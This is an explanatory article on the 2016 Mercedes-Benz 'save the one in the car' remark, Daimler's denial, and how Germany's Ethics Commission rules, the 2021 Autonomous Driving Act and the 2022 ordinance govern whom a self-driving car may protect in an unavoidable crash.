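# Mercedes-Benz's 2016 remark on protecting car occupants first, and Germany's rules on whom a self-driving car may protect

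## What did the Mercedes manager say, and how did Daimler and the government react?

In October 2016 the American magazine *Car and Driver* quoted a Mercedes-Benz manager, Christoph von Hugo, on what a self-driving car should do in a crash when it cannot save everyone. "Save the one in the car," he said. The magazine presented this as the company's plan for all its future self-driving cars, but Daimler, which then owned the Mercedes-Benz brand, disowned the report within two weeks. The policy in question, occupant priority, means programming a car to protect the people inside it ahead of people outside when it cannot protect both. A German government ethics commission, which had begun work a few days before the interview appeared, published 20 rules on the subject in June 2017, and a German ordinance of 2022 contains a related technical requirement.

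The remark concerned cars that Mercedes did not yet sell. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades automation on a scale from 0 to 5. InsideHook's *One Automaker Is Finally Accepting Responsibility for Its Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes Level 3 as automation in which the car drives but the person at the wheel must take over when prompted. At Level 4 the car does all the driving within defined conditions, and at Level 5 it does so everywhere. Nobody in a Level 4 car has to be ready to take over while it drives itself, so what it does in the last second before a collision depends on design decisions written into its software long before, whereas a human driver would swerve by reflex.

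The choice arises only in a dilemma, where every manoeuvre open to the car harms someone. Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, gave the usual example of a car that must either hit a concrete barrier at full speed or strike pedestrians and keep its passengers safe. He compared it to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone at a railway switch can divert a train from a group of people onto a track where it will kill one person or a smaller group. Unlike in the trolley problem, one of the possible victims may have bought the vehicle.

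Carmakers had good commercial reasons to keep quiet about this. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) described the problem in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, a year before the Paris show. In six online surveys, participants approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred for themselves a car that protects its passengers no matter what. They also disapproved of making self-sacrificing cars compulsory, and would be less willing to buy a car under such a rule. The three researchers wrote that manufacturers and regulators need to be consistent, avoid public outrage and avoid discouraging buyers, and that these aims may be incompatible. *Science* published the study in June 2016, and the motoring press covered it. WhichCar's *Mercedes says passengers more important than pedestrians* reported that 76 percent of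 respondents thought a driverless car should sacrifice its occupants rather than hit a crowd.

The dilemma is harder for a luxury brand. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* described the problem: if Mercedes promises to save the occupants, people picture rich people's cars running down everybody else, but if it promises to save the pedestrians, buyers learn that their Mercedes might kill them. Stevens, in *Future safety*, quoted a reader on the second option: "My property does not get to determine whether I live or die." According to NPR (2016), Michael Taylor, the reporter who interviewed von Hugo, said carmakers had until then avoided talking about who lives and who dies in a driverless crash.

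### The interview in Paris

Taylor wrote at least two articles about the interview, which took place at the Paris Motor Show. The earlier one, *Save the driver, says Benz* (Taylor, 2016), appeared on the Australian site carsales.com.au on 5 October 2016 and quoted von Hugo at some length. *Car and Driver* published the other on 7 October, according to Road Safety GB's *Blogs suggest vulnerable road users could be endangered by ‘driverless cars’* (2016).

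Von Hugo said that if you are certain you can save one person, you should "at least save that one. Save the one in the car." He added that if you can be sure of preventing only one death, preventing it is "your first priority".

Several of the shorter reports left out von Hugo's reason. He said the car could sacrifice itself to spare the people in front of it, but "you don't know what happens to them after that", because such situations are often very complex, so you save the ones you know you can save. Autohub, which carried a German agency report, added that the people the car had at first spared might still die after an uncontrolled swerve. His argument is about what a car can predict and control. He did not say that occupants matter more than other people, or that they deserve protection because they are customers.

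Other engineers shared his premise about uncertainty, though not necessarily his conclusion. In Science Media Center Germany's *Automatisiertes Fahren*, Hermann Winner, who headed the automotive engineering group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, commented on the launch of the ethics commission. He said that in any ethically interesting situation, the machine's predictions of what each option would lead to will be very uncertain, so ethical rules would have to be combined with models of probability. He called the result "fuzzy ethics" and doubted that an ethics council could supply it.

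Von Hugo also thought people were making too much of the question, which would come up much less often than they believed. He said that some crashes are physically impossible for any driver, human or automated, to avoid, and that 99 percent of the engineering work goes into preventing them. The aim was a car that avoids situations where it might have to choose. Christoph Stiller, who led the measurement and control institute at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, agreed in a comment for Science Media Center Germany. He said that drivers today extremely rarely have to choose whom or what to hit, that automated cars will face this choice just as rarely, and that such cases account for a tiny fraction of accidents.

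All of those remarks appear in quotation marks in one article or another, but the company policy appears in Taylor's own words. He wrote in *Car and Driver* that all of Mercedes-Benz's future Level 4 and Level 5 cars "will prioritize saving the people they carry", attributing this to von Hugo in indirect speech. He also wrote that Mercedes intended to program its cars "to save the people inside the car. Every time." In the carsales article, he mentioned only Level 4 cars and said that the company had "unequivocally" settled the choice between its passengers and one errant pedestrian or ten.

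Von Hugo may have said all this explicitly, but the carsales article, the longer text, includes neither Taylor's question nor a direct quotation of von Hugo saying what Mercedes will program. "Save the one in the car" could be an announcement, or it could equally be an engineer thinking aloud about a hypothetical that a journalist had just given him.

### The press and Daimler's denial

The press treated the remark as an announcement. Morris, writing for Fortune on 15 October, was among the more careful. He explained the reasoning, called it "broadly compelling", and noted that the decision would make the cars more attractive to buyers. Other outlets put pedestrians in the headline, as Brown did in *Mercedes's Self-Driving Cars Will Kill Pedestrians Over Drivers*. The cycling site road.cc, in *Mercedes-Benz chooses drivers in self-driving car safety debate*, asked its readers whether vulnerable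 road users should come first instead.

Morris added Daimler's response to his Fortune article on 20 October. Jalopnik printed the full seven-point response.

Daimler began with the principle that neither programmers nor automated systems have any right to weigh the value of human lives. This rules out both giving occupants priority and the self-sacrificing car that the survey participants had admired, because a car that killed its one passenger to save five pedestrians would also be weighing lives.

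The company then said that its development work focuses on avoiding dilemma situations completely, for example through a driving strategy that avoids risk. Von Hugo had told Taylor much the same. The only difference was that he also said what the car should do when avoidance fails, which Daimler's statement leaves open.

The third point was that Daimler had never "made a decision in favor of vehicle occupants", and that it aims at the highest possible safety for all road users. Read strictly, this is a weak denial, because a company with no Level 4 car on the market could truthfully say that it had made no such decision and still mean to make one. Daimler then made a stronger point, writing that German law does not allow anyone to favour one person at another's expense in this way, and that other countries have similar laws. If that was correct, Mercedes was not free to adopt occupant priority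 in Germany. Taylor had already noted in the carsales article that lawmakers in some markets might take the decision away from the company.

Daimler also deferred the matter, calling for a broad international discussion to clarify the law and the ethics and promising to implement both the legal framework and whatever society finds acceptable.

In its seventh point, Daimler complained that the press had misquoted one of its statements on the topic, but it did not say which words were wrong. Its email to Jalopnik added that the article had left out some of what von Hugo said. Jalopnik also reported that his remarks did not reflect the official corporate position. That is a different objection, since a manager can be quoted accurately while departing from the company's position.

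Comparing the printed versions partly tests the complaint about *Car and Driver*. The sentence about saving the one in the car is identical in Taylor's two articles, for *Car and Driver* and carsales, and in a third article in the British magazine *Auto Express*. Schaumann (2016) dates the *Auto Express* article to 11 October in a set of lecture slides, and WhichCar took its quotations from it. The differences elsewhere are small and do not change the sense. In the carsales and *Auto Express* versions, von Hugo speaks of knowing that "one thing, one death" can be prevented, and in *Car and Driver* only of "one death". *Car and Driver* is fuller in places. It has him saying "You could" a second time after "You could sacrifice the car", and it includes a remark, missing from carsales, that automated vehicles will not be able to prevent every crash either.

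These three matching reports are weaker evidence than they would normally be, because Taylor wrote two of them. The *Auto Express* quotations follow his carsales text so closely that they probably come from the same conversation or the same copy, although each outlet presented the interview as its own. In the one independent interview from the same show, Top Gear's *Q&A* (2016), von Hugo said an autonomous car has to cope with 100 percent of scenarios and even 98 percent reliability is not enough. Top Gear did not ask him whom the car should save.

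Only a recording or transcript could show whether missing words changed von Hugo's meaning, and none is known to have appeared. Jalopnik asked *Car and Driver* about the complaint and learned that nobody had yet told the magazine of a problem. Jalopnik promised to update its article if a transcript turned up, but the article has no such update. Carsales has not attached a correction to Taylor's piece either. Von Hugo therefore very likely said the quoted sentences, or something very close to them. It is unknown whether he was announcing a policy or had the authority to do so. The affair does not seem to have ended his career in the field. Baldwin (2026), in *Riding Along with Mercedes and its in-city driver assistance system*, rode through San Francisco with him and described him as a member of the company's driver assistance development team.

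Press coverage also went further than what David McCarthy, a spokesman for Mercedes-Benz Australia, had said. MediaPost's *Mercedes-Benz Says Driverless Car Would Save Passenger Over Pedestrian*, summarising a Daily Mail story, reported that the cars would hit a child if that saved the people inside. But it quoted McCarthy as saying only that if someone jumps out in front of the car, technology can do nothing "except reduce speed of impact". On Melbourne radio, in 3AW's *Can self-driving cars making ethical decisions?*, he said of the car, "We're not going to program it to make a choice", which is close to Daimler's position.

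The original claim kept circulating after Daimler denied it. On 25 October, five days after Morris had added Daimler's reply, Road Safety GB repeated the *Car and Driver* claim without that reply. *All things equal*, a 2025 study of how autonomous-vehicle experts reason about trolley problems, still reported that Mercedes-Benz had announced it would put occupants first. The study presumed a commercial motive, which is not the reason von Hugo gave.

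### The government's reaction

The German government had already given the question to a committee before von Hugo's answer was published. Transport Minister Alexander Dobrindt appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in July 2016. It first met on Friday 30 September, under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. According to Science Media Center Germany, one of its tasks was to clarify how automated vehicles should behave in an accident and possibly to develop guidelines for programmers. Taylor's first article came out five days after that meeting and the *Car and Driver* article a week after it, so the remark cannot have prompted the commission. Dobrindt wanted a commission because he planned to amend the Road Traffic Act that year to permit highly automated driving, as Science Media Center Germany's *Der Weg zum automatischen Auto* (2016)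 explained in mid-September. The government also wanted Germany to become the lead market for self-driving cars.

No direct response to von Hugo from Dobrindt or his ministry is documented, though a comment in a German newspaper may have escaped notice. Autohub's report, which gave Daimler's reply, quoted nobody from the government and noted only that the commission was at work. If Dobrindt did stay silent, reluctance to correct carmakers in public was not the reason. The Next Web's *Germany asks Tesla to nix 'Autopilot' in ads* (2016) reported on 17 October, during the Mercedes affair, that he had asked Tesla to stop advertising its driver assistance system as "Autopilot".

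Dobrindt had laid down some principles for the commission. Brown, in *Germany Outlines Three Laws of Robotics for Self-Driving Cars*, took three of them from an interview in the business weekly *WirtschaftsWoche*. A car must damage property rather than injure people, it must not classify people by features such as size or age, and the manufacturer is liable if something happens. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Transport ministry commission to determine ethical principles of automated driving* (2018), Dobrindt also gave the first two to the newspaper *Bild* and added that the manufacturer would be liable if the driver had used the autopilot correctly. Neither report gives the date of its interview. Both describe the commission's work as still to come, which suggests the summer or early autumn of 2016, although the Clean Energy Wire item is dated December 2018, a year and a half after the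 commission reported.

The principles do not rule out protecting occupants first. Brown read them more broadly, as a ban on decisions that harm one group of people over another, which would have prohibited this. The rule about property requires a car to wreck itself before it hurts anyone, but von Hugo's problem arises when wrecking the car would kill the person in it. The rule about classifying people forbids a car to prefer the young to the old, but it does not settle the choice between a passenger and a pedestrian of the same age and size.

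## What do the Ethics Commission's rules say about occupants and people outside the car?

None of the commission's 20 rules uses the word "occupant", so readers have to infer from Rules 5, 7, 8 and 9 and a few paragraphs of explanation whether a car may protect the people inside it first. A carmaker need not program its cars to kill their occupants for the sake of others, but it may not save the occupants by redirecting the danger onto people who had no part in creating it. The commission left much else open, partly because its members disagreed.

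### Who wrote the rules

The transport ministry asked the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving to develop "the necessary ethical guidelines" for such vehicles. Di Fabio chaired the commission, whose members included law professors, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the head of the consumer federation and the president of the ADAC, Germany's automobile club. Renata Jungo Brüngger, Daimler's board member for integrity and legal affairs, and Ulrich Eichhorn, head of research and development at Volkswagen, were also members. Daimler, which had just denied ever deciding in favour of occupants, therefore helped write the rules. No member came from an organisation of pedestrians or cyclists.

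The commission divided its work among five groups. Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law at Würzburg, led the group on "situations involving unavoidable harm". The full commission met five times at the ministry in Berlin and tried out experimental cars from several manufacturers. In January 2017 it questioned outside experts, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke about dilemma situations.

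The commission concentrated on Level 4 and Level 5 automation and assumed technology that nobody yet had. It conceded that no car could reliably predict and compare the consequences of each manoeuvre. Von Hugo had based his whole answer on that uncertainty, but for much of its reasoning the commission considered what a car should do if it could make those predictions.

### Rules 5 and 7: before the dilemma

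Rule 5 requires engineers to design cars so that critical situations, including dilemmas, do not arise. The commission's suggested means included keeping cars to traffic environments they can control, better sensors and brakes, signals to warn people at risk, and "intelligent" roads. Von Hugo and Daimler had also put avoidance first. But the commission added that cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, which gives people outside the car a definite benefit. For example, a car that drives slowly past a school delays its occupants to make other people safer, long before anyone is in danger.

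Rule 7 applies once a hazard has become unavoidable. It gives human life top priority, so the car must accept harm to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. This extends Dobrindt's principle about property to animals.

The commission knew that a rule favoring property damage over injury to people could still lead to injuries. For example, a collision that damages a road tanker or cuts off a city's electricity could injure many people later. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers can implement it and it should prevent the most harm in most cases.

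### Rule 8: unlawful but not culpable

Rule 7 gives no guidance when every option would kill someone. In Rule 8, the commission held that such decisions depend on the particular situation, including unpredictable behaviour, so they cannot be standardised, or programmed in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". It supported this with a distinction from German criminal law.

A German court first asks whether an act was unlawful, then whether the person who did it deserves blame. Under Section 34 of the Criminal Code, which CJAD's *Necessity* gives in English, someone who does harm to avert an imminent danger acts lawfully only if the interest he protects "substantially outweighs" the one he harms. A driver may therefore ruin a parked car to save a child, but he may not kill one person to save another, or even to save three, because the prevailing view among German lawyers is that no number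 of lives outweighs a single life.

Under Section 35, printed in CJAD's *Duress*, a person acts without guilt if he commits an unlawful act to avert an imminent danger to his own life or the life of a relative or someone close to him. The excuse fails if he could be expected to accept the danger, for example because he caused it.

*Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität* (Hilgendorf, 2017) collects essays on how this law applies to self-driving cars. In one, the criminal lawyer Frank Peter Schuster considers a driver who steers into a crowd to avoid an obstacle that would kill him. The driver acts unlawfully, and the people in the crowd have no duty to tolerate it, but he escapes punishment because he was under extreme mental pressure and his act at least saved a life.

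The programmer cannot use this excuse, because he makes his decision at a desk, perhaps years before the crash, under no such pressure, and the person he saves is normally a stranger. Schuster thought that someone who deliberately programmed a car to run over a cyclist instead of a group of small children might face a charge of manslaughter. The same problem applies to occupant priority, since an engineer who programs a Mercedes to swerve into a pedestrian has no claim to leniency, even though an owner who swerved to save himself may go unpunished.

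Schuster did not think the traditional cases fitted very well, though. German law treats killing by action as worse than failing to rescue, and a human driver can hold the wheel still and not intervene. A programmer does not have that option, because an instruction to brake in a straight line is as much an action as an instruction to swerve, and either may kill someone.

### Rule 9 and the hijacked aeroplane

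In Rule 9 the commission strictly prohibited any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Like Dobrindt's similar principle, this ban does not address whether a car may put its occupants first. The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which at first seems to contradict that ban. It ended the rule with a protection for bystanders, writing that people involved in generating mobility risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

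The ban on offsetting follows the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment of 15 February 2006 on the Aviation Security Act. The court held that the state may not shoot down an airliner full of innocent passengers, even when terrorists have hijacked it to use as a weapon. It reasoned that killing them to save people on the ground would reduce the passengers to mere instruments and so violate their human dignity, which Article 1 of the German constitution protects. The commission noted that lawyers and ethicists dispute the judgment, but it thought lawmakers should follow it.

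Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist at the Technical University of Munich and a member of the commission, explained in an interview in Just Auto why a program that reduces the number of victims can still be acceptable. The airliner holds real, identifiable people, whereas someone who writes a general program to reduce casualties does not know who the victims will be.

The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk of infection but will harm a few people. Nobody knows beforehand who they will be, so having the vaccine is still in everyone's interest. The same reasoning applies if a car must hit either a group of three people or one person standing alone, and each of the four is equally likely to be the one alone. Each has a 75 percent risk of dying if cars always hit the group, but a 25 percent risk if they always hit the single person. All four, including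 the one who is later killed, would therefore prefer in advance that cars hit the single person.

But the commission attached the condition that the program must reduce the risk to every road user equally. Giving occupants priority fails this condition, because a child who walks to school and never rides in a self-driving car would bear the extra risk and get none of the protection. The vaccination argument works only for people who might be either inside or outside the car.

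The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classed every killing or serious injury by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong and called the individual "sacrosanct". It said nobody has a duty to sacrifice himself for others, even when this is the only way to save them. But it allowed that things might be different when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them to save. In that case, it seemed reasonable to the commission to require the option with the fewest deaths. The commission admitted that it had not finished discussing this point satisfactorily or reached full consensus on it, and it recommended further study.

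The possible exception closely resembles a position Hilgendorf had set out in his own essay for the volume. He imagined three children jumping in front of a car that cannot stop. If it goes straight on it hits all three, if it steers right it hits two, and if it steers left it hits one. He would have it steer left, because all three children were already in the same danger. But if the car were heading for three injured people lying on the road while a fourth person stood safely at the roadside, he would not allow it to swerve, since this would take away the fourth person's chance of survival and give it to the others. In his view, the number of deaths matters only when choosing among people who already share a danger, and even then each death remains a wrong.

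The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair finds the commission's explanation inconsistent, and the text does read that way. The commission relies on the airliner judgment, then argues that cars are different because their victims are unknown, then declines to accept what follows from that difference, and then casts doubt on its refusal.

The best reply is that the commission was answering two separate questions: which program a manufacturer may install before anyone knows who the victims will be, and whether a person the program later kills has been wronged. The commission compared the program to an airbag. If an airbag goes off when it should not and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to reduce the risk. Similarly, a manufacturer could install a program that reduces injuries overall without implying that the victim's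 life counted for less.

The German government also read Rule 9 as a single scheme. When the Bundesregierung (2017) sent the report to parliament that August, it treated the bans on offsetting and on sacrificing non-involved parties as narrow conditions, within which a program to reduce injuries could be defensible. This reading removes much of the contradiction but not all of it, because a program to reduce casualties will sooner or later meet a case where fewer people die if the car steers at someone who was safe. Hilgendorf answered that the car must not do so. The commission as a whole did not clearly adopt his distinction, and its members could not agree on the point that would have required it to.

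### Self-protection and the non-involved

Section 1.7 of the report addresses whether self-protection comes before the protection of others. The commission reasoned that obliging someone whose role as driver or user is fixed in advance to give up his life for others in an emergency would be incompatible with his dignity. His fixed role matters because the vaccination argument applies only when the victims are still unknown, and the person in the car is the one potential victim whose position the programmer knows from the start. The commission therefore concluded that self-protection is "not per se subordinate" to the protection of innocent parties. It then repeated that those involved in mobility risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

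The two sentences concern the same people. The English version uses both "innocent parties" and "non-involved parties", but the German text has *Unbeteiligte* in both places, so the different English terms do not reconcile the sentences. The occupant's safety does not rank below that of non-involved parties, yet he may not sacrifice them. The German text also introduces the ban with *grundsätzlich*, which lawyers generally use for a principle that admits exceptions, where the English has "the fundamental principle".

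Both sentences can be true if sacrificing someone means turning a danger on them. An occupant may then decline to die for a bystander, but may not use the bystander to escape his own death. Hilgendorf's essay supports this reading. He wrote that a manufacturer may program a car to protect its occupants under all circumstances, except where they and others share the same danger, and that it has no duty to build in a self-destruct mechanism. He also opposed exposing previously safe people to a deadly risk, so his permission cannot extend to running them over.

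### Three cases

In the commission's own example, a highly automated car on a hillside road detects several children playing on the road. A human driver could go over the cliff and die, or risk the children's deaths. The commission objected to a programmer making this choice for the driver, since even a correct decision would be somebody else's decision about the driver's life. It did not say what the car should do. Lütge did so for a similar case, with a single child, a rock face on the right and a drop on the left. He said that programmers may not decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car can only brake as hard as possible.

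That follows from the rules, because the ban on offsetting makes the number of children irrelevant and the driver was in no danger until someone proposed the cliff. If the car kept going and killed the children, their deaths would still be a wrong. The result resembles occupant priority but is more limited. If nobody were inside, Rule 7 would require the car to go over the edge. And if the car could stop by scraping along the rock face and breaking the driver's arm, the commission's reasoning would support a program that does so, since it included preferring injury to death among the priorities a manufacturer might justify, though the rules do not clearly require such a program.

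In another case, a lorry has stopped dead ahead, and the car's occupant will die unless the car swerves onto the pavement, where it will kill a pedestrian. The rules forbid the swerve, because the occupant is using a vehicle that creates the risk, while the pedestrian was in no danger and is, on any plausible reading, a non-involved party. The same would be true if there were four people in the car. If von Hugo meant that a Mercedes should save its occupants even by killing a pedestrian in this way, his policy breaks Rule 9.

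The case is less clear when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the occupant will almost certainly die if the car stays on the road, while swerving has a 5 percent chance of killing the pedestrian. Swerving is hard to call a sacrifice, but it puts a safe person at risk. Hilgendorf thought that probability should count, even with lives at stake on both sides, and that most people would rather expose one or two others to a slight risk than kill someone for certain. He also doubted that anyone could put exact figures on such risks in a real accident. The commission set no threshold for such risks.

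The pedestrian on the pavement is the easiest person to classify. Cyclists and people crossing the road on foot take part in traffic, though they create less danger than a car does. Rule 9 protects them from a swerve if "non-involved" means people who create little or none of the danger, but not if it means people who are not using the road at all. The commission did not define the term, but elsewhere in the report it distinguished "other road users" from "other parties affected by road users", which somewhat supports the narrower reading. The children on the hillside are also hard to classify, as is a baby in the back seat, who uses the car without having chosen to.

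In the third case, an oncoming car skids across the centre line, a collision is certain, and the self-driving car can choose an angle that kills either its own occupant or the other driver. Both are motorists, so neither is non-involved, and one person dies either way. Both were already in danger, so Hilgendorf's permission to protect occupants under all circumstances no longer applies, and his principle of the lesser evil does not favour either person. Self-protection is not subordinate, but the commission did not say that it comes first. Its rules neither require a manufacturer to save its customer here nor clearly forbid it.

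If the oncoming car has stayed in its lane, and the self-driving car would have to veer into it to avoid the stopped lorry, the other driver was safe until the swerve. Hilgendorf would forbid the manoeuvre. If every motorist counts as involved, the sentence in Rule 9 about non-involved parties does not forbid it, so the objection has to come from the ban on offsetting and the airliner judgment. With four people in the self-driving car and one in the other, the ban on offsetting would weigh against a swerve that a program to reduce casualties would favour.

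## What does German law now let a manufacturer program?

The commission could only advise, but parliament and the transport ministry turned part of its advice into law in 2021 and 2022. A manufacturer that wants approval for a Level 4 car in Germany may not program it to protect its occupants ahead of everyone else, but does not have to put the people outside first either. The law gives much less guidance on what the car should do instead, and very few cars have to comply so far.

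### The law in October 2016

Daimler had claimed that German law already forbade favouring one person at another's expense. It could support this with general principles, but not with any statute on how to program a car. Those principles, which the commission later relied on, came from the criminal law on necessity and the 2006 airliner judgment.

However, criminal lawyers developed much of this law to decide whether to punish somebody after a death. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop in time and must hit people ahead, to the left or to the right. He thought a court certainly could not punish the driver for steering. In 1951 Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway goods wagon away from a full passenger train, knowing that it will kill three workers, and he did not think the official culpable. A court that declines to punish one person in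 an emergency has not approved a rule for thousands of cars, and Kirchmair, the legal scholar who found the commission's reasoning inconsistent, warns against reading such answers as instructions for programmers.

No authority examined crash programs in advance either. The Road Traffic Act had no provisions on automated driving until 2017, when parliament permitted cars that drive themselves while a driver stays ready to take over. According to the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022), which contains the draft ordinance and an explanatory memorandum, European approval rules previously assumed that every vehicle had a driver, and Germany's federal states allowed driverless technology only in tests with a safety driver on board. Mercedes therefore could not have sold the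 cars von Hugo was describing for driverless use in Germany, regardless of their software.

Daimler was right about the clearest case, in which a car saves its occupant by killing someone who was safe. Its claim was too broad for collisions in which both people are already in danger. The commission could not settle those cases in 2017.

### From the commission's report to the Road Traffic Act

In August 2017 the federal government answered the commission's report with an action plan. It promised a legal framework for programming "driving computers" that would make the commission's principles for unavoidable accidents binding, which suggests it did not think existing law already made them binding. It named three principles: cars should avoid such situations as far as possible, preventing injury to people always comes before preventing damage to property, and nobody may rank people by personal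 features.

That list omits two parts of Rule 9, the ban on offsetting and the protection of non-involved parties. The government knew about both, because it included them in its summary of the report at the start of the same document. It probably left them off the list because the commission had asked for more study. In the plan, the government promised to continue the research and debate on dilemmas and to prepare for a public institution to accompany the work.

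The Autonomous Driving Act, in force since July 2021, kept to the shorter list. Section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act now requires every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system with three properties:

- Its design must serve to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it must take account of their importance, with human life ranking highest.
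- If the unavoidable choice is between human lives, it must not weight them further by personal characteristics.

The Act does not generally prohibit offsetting lives against one another, nor does it require a car to save the larger number. A manufacturer might argue that a system for reducing harm should hit one person instead of five. But the constitution ranks above the Act, and the authority that approves the car must respect it. The airliner judgment would therefore still count against this argument if the one person would otherwise have been safe.

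The Act left a gap concerning occupants. Being inside the car is not a personal characteristic like age or sex, so in 2021 a manufacturer could have argued that giving occupants priority complied with the wording of Section 1e(2).

### The Mercedes rule

The ministry closed this gap in the ordinance that sets the technical requirements. It sent its draft to the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, in February 2022. According to JD Supra's *German Federal Council Clears the Way* (2022), the Bundesrat dealt with the draft on 20 May after months of delay, and the ministry adopted the ordinance in June.

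The first annex begins by giving the highest priority to the safety of all road users, uninvolved third parties and occupants. Under point 1.1, the car must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by an evasive manoeuvre that endangers nobody inside or outside. The next rule, which bears on Mercedes's remark, covers a car that can avoid a collision threatening its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of other road users or uninvolved third parties. The car must not treat the protection of those people as subordinate (*nachrangig*) to the protection of its occupants. Kirchmair's translation of the adopted ordinance matches the draft on this point.

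This bars manufacturers from putting occupants first, but it does not require them to put people outside the car first. The commission had written that self-protection is not in itself subordinate to the protection of innocent parties, and the ministry wrote almost the same thing with the two groups swapped. Together, the two sentences put everyone on the same level. The Mercedes rule alone would not stop a manufacturer from putting outsiders first, but such a program would fit badly with the annex's opening, where occupants share the highest priority.

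Equal rank is easy to apply when the risks differ. A program that compares only the probabilities would swerve if staying on course meant near-certain death for the occupant and swerving meant a 5 percent risk to a pedestrian. It would also expose the occupant to a 5 percent risk to save a pedestrian from near-certain death, so it subordinates neither of them. The ordinance calls for something like this comparison. Section 3(8) requires the car to identify people, animals and objects around it, predict their movements, weigh the risks to all the legal interests affected and choose a manoeuvre accordingly.

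Other provisions still make it doubtful that a manufacturer may program the swerve. The duty to take evasive action covers only manoeuvres that endanger nobody. In its test criteria for vehicles that cut in, the ministry gave braking precedence over a swerve that would no longer succeed, and allowed evasive manoeuvres only if they complied with point 1.1. A cautious manufacturer would have the car brake hard in its lane, as Lütge recommended for the child on the mountain road.

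When the occupant and a pedestrian face equal risks, ranking them equally doesn't determine whom the car should protect. A program that chose at random between the occupant and a pedestrian on the pavement would arguably satisfy the Mercedes rule, because it favours neither. But it would violate the commission's Rule 9 whenever it sent the car onto the pavement. In this respect, the ordinance protects the pedestrian less than the commission's rules do.

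If a self-driving car veers into an oncoming car to escape a stopped lorry, Rule 9 might not protect the oncoming driver as a non-involved party, even if he is keeping to his lane. The Mercedes rule does protect him, because it covers "other participants" in the surrounding traffic as well as uninvolved third parties. It also makes clear that cyclists and people crossing the road are protected, since they belong to one group or the other.

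The rule covers collisions that the self-driving car can avoid, so it does not quite cover a case where an oncoming car has skidded across the centre line and the self-driving car can only choose the angle of impact. An approval authority would probably still apply the same principle, because the annex gives everyone's safety the highest priority.

Kirchmair writes that the ministry introduced the rule, which he calls the "Mercedes rule", in response to the Mercedes official's statement. The memorandum's comments on the individual provisions neither support nor contradict him, because they don't mention von Hugo or Mercedes and cover all the annexes in one short paragraph about technical precision and the need for future updates. His explanation is plausible, since the rule describes almost exactly the choice von Hugo discussed. But the ministry could also have wanted to restore part of Rule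 9 that the Act had left out, which would have required a similar sentence even without von Hugo's interview.

### Standing passengers

The ordinance makes one allowance for occupants that can increase the risk to people outside. Passengers who stand in a shuttle bus, or sit without seat belts, may fall if it brakes hard. The ministry therefore limited acceleration in normal operation to 2.4 metres per second squared for vehicles carrying such passengers. It used the same figure for braking when it calculated which collisions these vehicles must be able to avoid, and 6 metres per second squared for other vehicles.

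The calculation concerns a road user who cuts into the lane ahead. The vehicle must avoid hitting him if the time to collision at that moment is at least

*v*/(2*a*) + *τ*/2 + *t*

where *v* is the closing speed, *a* the deceleration, *τ* the time the brakes need to reach it and *t* a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. The first term is the important one. A vehicle that loses its closing speed at a steady rate travels, relative to the other road user, half as far as it would have done in the same time without braking, and so it needs a gap worth *v*/(2*a*) seconds at the original speed.

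At a closing speed of 60 km/h, a car with belted occupants needs 1.64 seconds to avoid a crash, and a shuttle with standing passengers needs 3.63. If somebody cuts in two seconds before a collision would occur, the ordinance requires the car, but not the shuttle, to avoid the crash.

This shifts some risk from the passengers to the person in front, but it does not contradict the Mercedes rule, which concerns threats to the occupants' lives. The ministry also allowed harder braking where circumstances justify it, for example when everyone on board is wearing a seat belt. Where a collision is unavoidable, it told manufacturers to reduce speed as much as possible while considering the danger that braking and impact pose to the occupants. Such situations will arise much more often than a choice between two deaths.

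### Which cars the rule binds, and who checks

The Mercedes rule applies to vehicles with an autonomous driving function in approved operating areas. The Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2022), a list of changes that its committees proposed to the draft, equates this with Level 4. The rule does not cover driver assistance or Level 3 systems. Police, military, fire and rescue vehicles on official duty are exempt from the ordinance's ordinary procedures.

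Test vehicles can be exempt too. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal authority that approves motor vehicles, may exempt them from Section 1e and nearly all of the ordinance, including the annex with the Mercedes rule. A technically reliable supervisor must then be on site and able to override the system at any time. This exemption matters because most of Germany's Level 4 activity so far has been testing.

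Before a car can enter regular service, the KBA must approve the vehicle, and the responsible authority, usually one in the federal state, must approve the area where it will operate. The local registration office then registers the car.

At the first stage, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the requirements of the annex and submits a safety concept, a description of how the vehicle functions and a catalogue of test scenarios. The KBA chooses scenarios from that catalogue, and the tests combine driving on public roads with simulations and manoeuvres on a test track. They must show that the vehicle is safer than one with a human driver. Under the ordinance, the manufacturer writes the catalogue, whereas in 2017 the government had planned to give a scenario catalogue to a neutral body, which would use it to draw up general requirements.

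The ministry adapted its collision-avoidance criteria from a United Nations regulation on emergency braking. Throughout its speed range, the vehicle must avoid pedestrians crossing at up to 7 km/h and cyclists crossing at up to 25 km/h. The criteria cover whether the vehicle hits anyone, but none covers which of two people it protects.

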